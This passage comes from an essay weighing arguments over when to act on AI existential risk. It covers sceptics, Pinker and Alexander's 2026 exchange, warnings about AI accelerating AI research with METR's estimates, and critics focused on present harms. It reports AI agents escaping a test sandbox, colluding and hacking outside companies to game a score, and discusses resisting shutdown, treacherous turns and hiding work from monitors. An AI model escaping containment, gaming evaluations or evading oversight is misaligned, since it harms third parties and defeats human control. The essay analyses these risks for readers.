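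By 2023, Ng was asking how AI would kill people, which is harder for his opponents to answer than when it would. His test of GPT-4 settles only a small part of that question, because GPT-4 in 2023 mostly answered questions, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could act on other people's computers. That attack killed nobody, and the path from such incidents to extinction is still disputed.

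### Preparing for the wrong machine

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was more sceptical of early research than Toby Ord. He debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008 and returned to it in a 2017 post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*. "Foom" is slang for a single project's AI improving itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson argued that this scenario was the main justification for a large effort so far in advance, and he thought it unlikely. If many firms instead improve AI in small steps, people living with the later systems will see their actual faults and know more about how to fix them.

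On this view, the date when the change begins matters less than its speed. A gradual change that begins in 2030 could leave more room for correction than a sudden one in 2080. The record so far favours Hanson, since several competing companies have improved their models release by release and none has left the others far behind. But Good's argument depends on AI systems doing most of the work of building their successors, and both sides are still relying on judgement about what happens then, because the record so far cannot settle it.

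Yann LeCun is one of the most distinguished sceptics. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks. In May 2024 he wrote that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat" before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people. He compared calls for such work to a demand in 1925 for safety measures on jets that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that engineers would have struggled to make such aircraft safe before the turbojet was invented.

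The comparison holds for engineering but is weaker for institutions. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, decades before passenger jets, so officials had a system to build on when jets arrived. LeCun could fairly answer that aeroplanes were already flying and crashing when that regulation began.

LeCun argues on technical grounds that language models are the wrong design altogether. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In talks in 2023, he reasoned that if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent and permanent, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. At a 1% error rate, a 100-token answer would be correct about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never.

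The arithmetic is correct, but its two assumptions are doubtful. A model can notice a mistake and go back, and a program that tests its own code can discard a failed attempt. Models now routinely write working programs far longer than 1,000 tokens, which they could not do if LeCun's formula described them. His broader claim is harder to test. He argues that text alone does not teach a machine how the physical world behaves, and that real intelligence needs an internal model of that world to plan with. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and founded a company to build systems with such a model.

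If LeCun is right, much of today's safety research concerns a design that will be replaced. But his alternative would plan towards goals, and he proposes to keep it safe by building in objectives that act as guardrails. Objectives can be badly chosen, as in Wiener's example of a bottle factory that could bankrupt its owner by maximising output. LeCun thinks engineers will get the objectives right by trial and improvement, much as they made jet engines reliable, while Russell thinks that stating them correctly is the central problem. The disagreement can't be settled yet because nobody has built the machine that would test it.

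### Chances to stop later

Waiting costs less if people will get further opportunities to prevent disaster. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of this idea from books and the press and set them out as a formal argument. Its premises are that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, and that people could intervene at any of them. The checkpoints they list are:

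- whether to build a superintelligence at all;
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs, such as energy and chips;
- whether to automate the economy completely;
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- whether to shut it down if it begins to threaten people.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is simple: "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and hardware, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and would therefore want to preserve them. In their view, only a fully automated economy would end that dependence, and it is far enough off that people would have many chances to reconsider. In 2016 the Google executive Eric Schmidt suggested that people would notice an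 AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he worried mainly about malicious use.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. Such a machine would, by definition, plan and persuade far better than people do, and they think it could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself elsewhere before anyone could switch it off. This reply rests on the definition of a superintelligence, and no observation supports or contradicts it. It also leaves out dangerous systems that are not overwhelmingly clever, which an off switch might be able to stop.

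They consider the decision whether to build one a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. There is some evidence on both points. Models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and methods for explaining what happens inside a model can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. No laboratory paused after the pause letter of 2023. (Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published that letter.) In 2026 company leaders began to propose a coordinated slowdown, which makes the checkpoint less hypothetical, though the proposal falls well short of a decision not to build.

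The argument also proves less than its users need. Even if every premise is true, it shows only that people can prevent a catastrophe, not that they will. Checkpoints are a weak reason for putting off discussion, because officials and engineers can act at a checkpoint only if someone has already worked out what to look for and who has the authority to stop.

A related argument is that AI threatens people only through human failings such as carelessness, gullibility and malice. On this view, governments and companies already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so they need not spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this would reduce many serious risks, but they object that researchers working separately and sensibly could still produce a dangerous combination. A defender could call that a failing too, but if every technological accident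 counts as human failure, the advice to reduce human failure is too vague to follow. Finding out which failings matter most may also require studying the extreme scenarios.

### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a sceptical argument that could hold even if advanced AI is near and models are already strong. It puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing better methods from building products and from adoption, in which organisations rearrange their work around those products. Adoption is usually the slowest. Electric dynamos were available for nearly forty years before factory productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain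 their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished a system's capability from its power to change the world around it. People decide how much power to give a system, and usually want to see it work in minor roles before they trust it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected supervising AI to become a growing part of human work. They distrusted numerical estimates of the risk of catastrophe, and preferred policies that make society more resilient whatever AI turns out to be.

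If Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is a real danger, however, an AI could behave well while it is weak and turn against people once it is powerful. Its good conduct in minor roles would then not show how it would behave in major ones. Neither side can yet point to a decisive case.

Recent incidents are more relevant to the argument about slow adoption. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) uses the example of an OpenAI agent that breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. An agent can break into an organisation's computers even if the organisation has not adopted it. Slow adoption limits what AI does with permission, but it gives much less protection against a system that its developer has connected to the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach can still account for these incidents as security failures of a familiar kind, to which familiar remedies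 such as limited access and monitoring apply.

In November 2025 the two men and several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, published a list of their shared views. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a sufficiently strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagreed about whether that was likely to happen.

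### What alarm can cost

Sceptics think false warnings about AI do harm beyond embarrassment, which weakens the case for warning early. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, argues that people have turned philosophical thought experiments into proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. LeCun fears that rules written in alarm would concentrate control of AI in a few companies.

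Weiss-Blatt also gives an example of the benefits that a halt might prevent. In October 2026 security experts used AI to look for weaknesses that people had missed, and discovered two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly two-thirds of the web. European governments took websites offline for repairs. She notes that the result might have been far worse if criminals with the same tools had found the flaws first.

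The example is fair, but it supports both sides, because it shows both that AI can help defenders and why people worry about powerful models in the wrong hands. A halt on training stronger models would have left these experts the tools they already had, though it would delay better ones. The surveillance measures Weiss-Blatt describes are proposals, and how much harm they would do depends on whether governments adopt them.

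Korman argues instead that the real danger from AI is a mundane one of computer security, and that the laboratories make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". That is plausible, since staff who spend their time imagining a superintelligence may neglect passwords and permissions. But a breach alone is not enough to establish why security was neglected. Commercial haste would produce the same result, and people who fear loss of control cite such breaches as evidence for their own side.

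The trade-off is a simple inequality, even if nobody can fill in the numbers. Suppose a catastrophe would do harm equal to *L*, and a delay of *d* years would lower its probability by *p* but give up benefits worth *B* a year. The delay is worth having if *p* × *L* is greater than *d* × *B*. If the harm equals a thousand years of benefits, a one-year delay is worth having once it cuts the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

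Sceptics distrust this kind of calculation because a large enough *L* can justify almost anything. Scott Alexander himself warned in 2015 that machines might be misled by similar reasoning. The better reply to the sceptics is that delayed benefits usually still arrive, while extinction is final. That reply is weaker when fears produce bad rules, because the rules can outlast the fears, and it fails if delay does not lower the risk.

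### Pinker and Alexander, autumn 2026

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. He was angry about what he saw as Pinker's personal attacks on people who fear AI, which Pinker denied making. Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, arguing that debates before a voting audience reward quips and dominance. He praised Alexander warmly but called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips.

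One of Pinker's objections was that such scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He argued that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026) answered on 6 October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that he needed only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argued that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument that improvement must stop just short of the human level.

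Alexander also reviewed Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 the two had taken part in a long exchange about GPT-3, which could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Aaronson (2022) wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that he and Alexander were more impressed by the model's abilities, while Pinker and others were more impressed by its blunders. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed that larger models would still make such mistakes. In 2023 Pinker doubted that ChatGPT would "improve exponentially". GPT-4 could answer the trophy question correctly. Alexander added that an internal OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, though he was relying on the company's own claim.

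On the limits of language models, the evidence favours Alexander, at least with regard to Pinker's particular expectations. It is less clear whether intelligence is one thing. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania had earlier suggested to Pinker that arguments over *g*, the general factor behind IQ scores, had led people to imagine a single scale running across species and machines. Alexander used *g* to argue against Pinker, who has defended it in humans. Alexander cited studies that found a similar factor in rats and primates, and pointed out that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts.

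That last pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Each generation of models has generally had more computing power and more training than the one before, so all its skills would tend to improve together even if they were largely unrelated. Pinker's point about experiments also still holds. However clever a machine is, it may have to wait for a lab culture to grow or a trial to finish. This could slow a dangerous AI, but people face the same limit, so it would not stop the AI from outdoing them.

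According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, Pinker also argued that the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and that the paperclip story assumes a system that madly pursues a single goal. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had argued similarly in 2019 that evolution gave animals a survival instinct and that machines have no such history.

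The usual reply, which Swoboda and colleagues attribute to Bostrom and others, is that a system with almost any goal does better if it keeps running and has more resources. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake. This logic is sound for a machine that pursues its goal relentlessly. Experiments are needed to establish how closely trained models resemble such a machine, and Pinker's doubt is reasonable until they do.

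Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a much longer reply published on 23 November, begins with the ending of *AI 2027* in which humanity dies. A superintelligent AI waits until people seem to have solved alignment, brings them cures and prosperity, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because they are in its way. Pinker notes that the forecasters had named 2027, then about six weeks off, as their most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. However, the killing in the scenario comes in mid-2030, so a peaceful 2027 would count against the scenario's pace but would not refute its account of the danger. This AI also has little in common with a simple-minded maker of paperclips, so ridiculing one scenario does not refute the other.

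Pinker also pointed to Alexander's published estimates that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is between one in five and one in three. He dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. But a person who refuses to give a number still has to decide how much precaution is justified.

Pinker admitted in his September letter, IT之家 reports, that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He found it ironic that many of the people driving that race came from the circle that had been warning about it. Others who reject predictions of doom also accept that the technology is powerful. In *2023*, an essay on why he is not a "doomer", Dean Ball recalls that GPT-2 failed at simple classification tasks in his policy research. By 2023,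 models could do those tasks easily, and that year he began to think that real AI might be on the horizon.

The dangers Pinker takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that act without restraint. He wants careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow development. In a satirical letter in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Robbins observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. The two still disagree about whether companies should slow down, but neither says, as Ng did in 2015, that safety work can wait. Independent inspectors need time to train, and they are of little use if they start after companies have released the agents they were supposed to check.

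## The case that the time to act is now

People who defended early warnings had mostly argued that preparation takes time. In 2026, many people inside the AI companies instead warned that new models might soon arrive so quickly that nobody could finish checking one before it was used to help build the next.

Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems.
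2. This could speed up progress until people can no longer follow the research or test new models properly.
3. Models have already broken out of tests and attacked outside computers, so today's containment is too weak even for today's models.
4. Slowing down will be harder once the acceleration is under way, so the safeguards have to come before the next advances.

The claims about research and break-outs concern things that have already happened, so they can be checked against evidence now. The claims about lost oversight and the harm from delay are predictions.

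### Amodei's early essays

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the first of these claims in January in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He wrote that AI might be only one or two years away from the point where one generation of models builds the next without people, in a passage on AI research that Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the essay more useful for its remedies than for its warnings.

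By June, Amodei was writing about how slowly governments act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. By contrast, he wrote, AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### The Hugging Face incident

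In July OpenAI tested how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. The agents escaped the locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they did this by themselves to score higher on the test.

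The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI found out four days later, on 20 July, that a swarm of its own agents was probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. It told the public the next day.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

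The incident is good evidence that existing containment can fail in several ways at once. The agents communicated when they should not have been able to, they escaped, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify them. The incident is also evidence that a system with a harmless goal may seize resources to reach it, a possibility that earlier debates had considered only in theory. These agents took over other people's computers to get a better score, though roughly 500 of the 1,200 did not join in.

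The attack was not a full loss of control, and METR did not find that the agents were trying to gain lasting power. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that it nevertheless followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. These differences are large, but Christiano expects them to narrow because developers train models to get high scores, and penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

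Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported that month in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic had configured those tests wrongly, so the breaches are weaker evidence that models will break out of a well-built test. But the breaches were months old when the public heard of them, and people could reasonably cite that delay as a reason to put outside inspectors in the laboratories.

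### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it. By 2 August, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran the company Safe Superintelligence.

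The signatories asked for less than the title suggests. They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted these tools to be available if they were ever needed. OpenAI supported them in similar terms, saying that the world would need to slow down "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

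The lead-time argument also applies to the means of slowing down. A company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival, so a slowdown needs agreement between companies and eventually between governments, as well as a way to check that everyone complies. None of this can be arranged in a week. People who doubt that a slowdown will ever be necessary can still want the option, which may explain why so many employees of competing companies were able to agree.

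### Coxon and Amodei in September

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. According to *Als AI één kans op vijf heeft om ons te vernietigen*, a Dutch opinion article in Joop, he said the industry was ignoring the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. His departure received wide attention, and TIME used it as the starting point for its cover story, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026). Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, and Coxon did not think its care was enough, though a resignation is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

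Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and he asked AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed to get there in three steps:

- outside evaluators would work inside the AI companies;
- the companies would coordinate the pace of their progress;
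- governments would cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic promised to take only the first of the three steps by itself. That step is the easiest for a single company because it does not require rivals to agree. Evaluators can tell the public how fast a company is moving and whether its safeguards work, but they do not slow anything down. The slowdown would have to come from the other two steps, which depend on competitors and governments.

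### Irving, Christiano and Wang

Geoffrey Irving had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and then served as chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME on 3 October, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone at about 50%. He expected human actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, and he called for an immediate pause in AI development.

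Irving said that he was not claiming precision and that his figure reflected several unresolved basic disputes about AI. He did not expect anyone to resolve them until it was too late to change course, so people who wait for agreement would be waiting until it could no longer help. His case against waiting is stronger than his case for the number. Unresolved disputes are a good reason to avoid an estimate close to zero or 100%, but not a reason to choose 50% over 10% or 80%. The exact number may hardly matter for Irving's purpose, since a 10% chance that everyone dies would also justify drastic action if a pause reduced that chance.

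Christiano, speaking for himself, gave the most detailed version of the case in three public lectures in Toronto in the second week of November. He had helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the American government's AI agency. Geoffrey Hinton, after whom the lectures are named, introduced him. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that both men thought the time left to solve alignment was shrinking fast. Hinton's best-known estimate had been a 10 to 20% chance that AI would end humanity within thirty years.

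Christiano began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the American army. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require that. Irving's estimate is for a different outcome, in which everyone dies.

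He said that no model or set of past cases could supply a probability, so any figure was somebody's opinion. If developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way, he thought a takeover would be about as likely as not. He hoped they would not do that and that the real probability was therefore much lower, but he still considered it exceptionally high. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked him about the coming year, and he answered that the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) is a fair headline for this answer, though a little firmer than what he said.

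Christiano also told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Multiplying one-third by 50% gives about 17%, which is consistent with his remark that the risk at full speed would be well above 10%. All of these figures come from one person's judgement.

He expected such speed because of AI's progress in mathematics. In October, he argued, AI had produced more mathematical advances than the previous decade, and the same might happen in AI research. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) includes his reservations that AI research is messier than mathematics and more limited by the supply of computing power. But the companies are also putting far more effort into automating it. He predicted that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to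 follow and would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, even though those systems can hide what they are doing.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, added his own warning. Two days earlier the mathematician Levent Alpoge had announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, often considered the hardest open problem in mathematics. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, described the work as unchecked, but the Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reported that the proof had passed several computer checks and that independent mathematicians had told *Scientific American* it was almost certainly valid.

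Wang concluded that a lack of intelligence was no longer holding AI back. He wrote that the remaining gaps were specialist know-how, experiments and "plumbing", and he thought AI research was much less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unrestrained recursive self-improvement. He also criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and think the only question is how to make it safe.

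The comparison with the Riemann Hypothesis probably makes AI research look too easy. A computer can check a finished proof step by step, but a researcher with a new idea for training a model may need weeks of expensive computing to learn whether it works. Wang counted experiments among the remaining gaps. His request that the industry depart from its "default path" was also vague. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, the most specific measure he mentioned came in a separate post, where he recalled Mark Zuckerberg's proposal that AI companies use most of their computing power to serve customers, not for recursive self-improvement.

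### How much AI speeds up AI research

Most of the detailed public evidence on this question comes from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.

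These figures describe who does the work, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, AI that writes code ten times faster would make their research about 1.8 times faster, and even instant code would only double its speed. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in his own name, centered on the same limit. One participant said his team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

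METR has twice examined Anthropic's claims about its own speed. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a February risk report did not adequately support the company's claims about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

Anthropic has a formal threshold for AI speeding up AI progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses it when its models are improving, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI is plausibly the cause rather than more computing power or other resources. By then, Anthropic intends to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything AI does in its development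 work. In August, the company did not believe it had crossed the threshold.

METR then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to interviews and to test results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the company's public August report had understated the acceleration.

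Other estimates from the same autumn differ, partly because they measure different things. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range for METR's estimate and an earlier figure that Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls a lower figure from the documents for Opus 5.5. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports what employees thought of their own productivity.

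| Estimate | Speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times | Pace of model improvement |
| Anthropic, with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Pace of model improvement, without the newest internal models |
| METR, from test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Trend since October 2025, including unreleased models |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks |
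| Anthropic staff, in informal polls | About 12 times | Each person's own productivity |

METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little thought and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. The arithmetic of partial speed-ups would give roughly the gap between 12 and 2 even if the employees had judged themselves correctly.

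METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If that estimate is right, AI contributed nearly ten months of the extra year's worth of progress Anthropic made in the past year. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and AI could not yet make the most important contributions alone. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

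This evidence has weaknesses. The test scores cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate progress on other tasks. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but it depends on the companies for access. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

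Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings and defended the deletions. In a reply published in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to develop AI faster. That is a sensible reason if speed is the danger, but the deletions also mean that the public must decide about an urgent risk without seeing the best evidence for it.

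Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the full version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. In its stock market listing documents, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. The threshold requires Anthropic to double its fastest earlier rate, and it may not yet have done so if growth before October 2025 was unusually slow. Either way, the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is much stronger than it was in the spring, though only for one company.

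The claim about oversight has less evidence behind it. If models improve twice as fast, a six-month safety review has to cover what used to be a year's progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, the time for checking shrinks further with each round. But companies can hire more reviewers or use AI to help them, and people still directed the research at Anthropic in October. METR's measurements gave reason to expect trouble with oversight, but they didn't show that it had already broken down.

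### Whether the acceleration will continue

A doubling in the speed of progress could happen once or be the start of a much larger acceleration, and how soon anyone has to act depends heavily on which it is. If one "step" is the progress that used to take a year, then after a single doubling every step takes six months, and ten steps take five years. If instead each step takes half as long as the one before, the steps last six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and they all fit into one year, however many there are.

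If the next step takes *a* months and each later step takes *r* times as long as the one before, with *r* below 1, all the steps together take *a* / (1 − *r*) months. With *a* at six months, the total is 12 months when *r* is 0.5 and 60 months when *r* is 0.9. No real process continues this way forever, but the formula shows why people who accept the same measurement can expect superintelligence next year or not for a long time. METR's doubling is evidence about *a*. Cotra's observation that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on *r*, because it assumes that the acceleration keeps building on itself.

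Tom Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he became much more confident that AI would soon be able to do all of AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Progress will keep accelerating only if better models supply much more research labour, the extra labour speeds up research despite limited computing power, and faster research produces better models.

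He thought that METR's findings strongly supported the link from better models to more labour. He was less sure about computing power. Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace without running into a shortage, which rules out the most pessimistic views of how much computing power limits progress, but a shortage could still appear later. Some improvements may also work only on larger models, which need more computing power whether people or AI design them. As for the last link, part of the recent progress came from AI having become easier to improve, so less of the acceleration can be credited to AI doing the research.

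METR saw no sign of an obstacle big enough to stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. The evidence is therefore enough to take a runaway acceleration in 2027 seriously as a possibility, but not to show that it is likely.

### A slower pace or a halt

The people who issued these warnings wanted different things. Amodei wanted AI to keep improving, but more slowly, so that safety measures could keep up. The employees wanted only the ability to slow down. Irving wanted development to pause now. The strictest proposal had come in January, when a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, arguing that other measures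 could reduce the risk of extinction but not to an acceptable level.

Christiano's proposal falls between a slower pace and a general halt. He wants companies to stop looking for better training methods until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said. He argues that a company may discover that its newest model is dangerous and want to hold it back, but this achieves nothing if a rival or a foreign government has already stolen the model or the method for training it. Security therefore has to be in place first, and it takes time to build. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up the proposal as a pause until both security and alignment are ready.

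This is the best argument for acting before the acceleration goes further, because it does not depend on knowing when superintelligence will arrive. But the leading companies would have to stop together. If one stopped alone, its competitors could use the time to catch up, and Christiano acknowledges that a company or country also takes risks by going without AI systems that others are using. A pause in research would also be hard to verify, since a better training method may exist only as a few pages of code.

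Supporters of a slower pace and supporters of a halt disagree most about whether people can learn to control AI while they continue to improve it. Amodei's plan assumes that they can if they have more time. Christiano expects that better scoring and fewer opportunities to cheat will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single existing method better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. The remaining hope, as he described it to Patel, is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. People who consider that hope reasonable have grounds to continue carefully, while those who don't have reason to think a slower pace would only postpone the same danger.

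## The case for discussing present harms first

Many people who want governments to act on AI immediately are concerned about present harms rather than superintelligence, such as police arresting someone because software matched the wrong face, or a worker developing post-traumatic stress from filtering a chatbot's output. They say that researchers have already documented such harms, and that talk of human extinction draws attention or resources away from them. Both sides call this the distraction argument.

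Andrew Ng and Steven Pinker objected to predictions of catastrophe mainly because they found them remote or implausible. People who put present harms first mostly share those doubts, but they also object that officials who spend time on imagined disasters have less time to help people whom AI is hurting now. That objection could be sound even if the disasters are possible.

### The reply to the pause letter

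DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, published the best-known statement of this view on 31 March, in reply to the pause letter. Gebru wrote it with the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The pause letter had cited a 2021 paper by the same four, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models. Mitchell objected to the citation. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

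The four complained that the signatories had not addressed any of three harms already under way. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale to build products that enriched a few firms. Synthetic text and images were repeating old prejudices and making information less reliable. Power was also becoming concentrated in a few hands, which made inequality worse.

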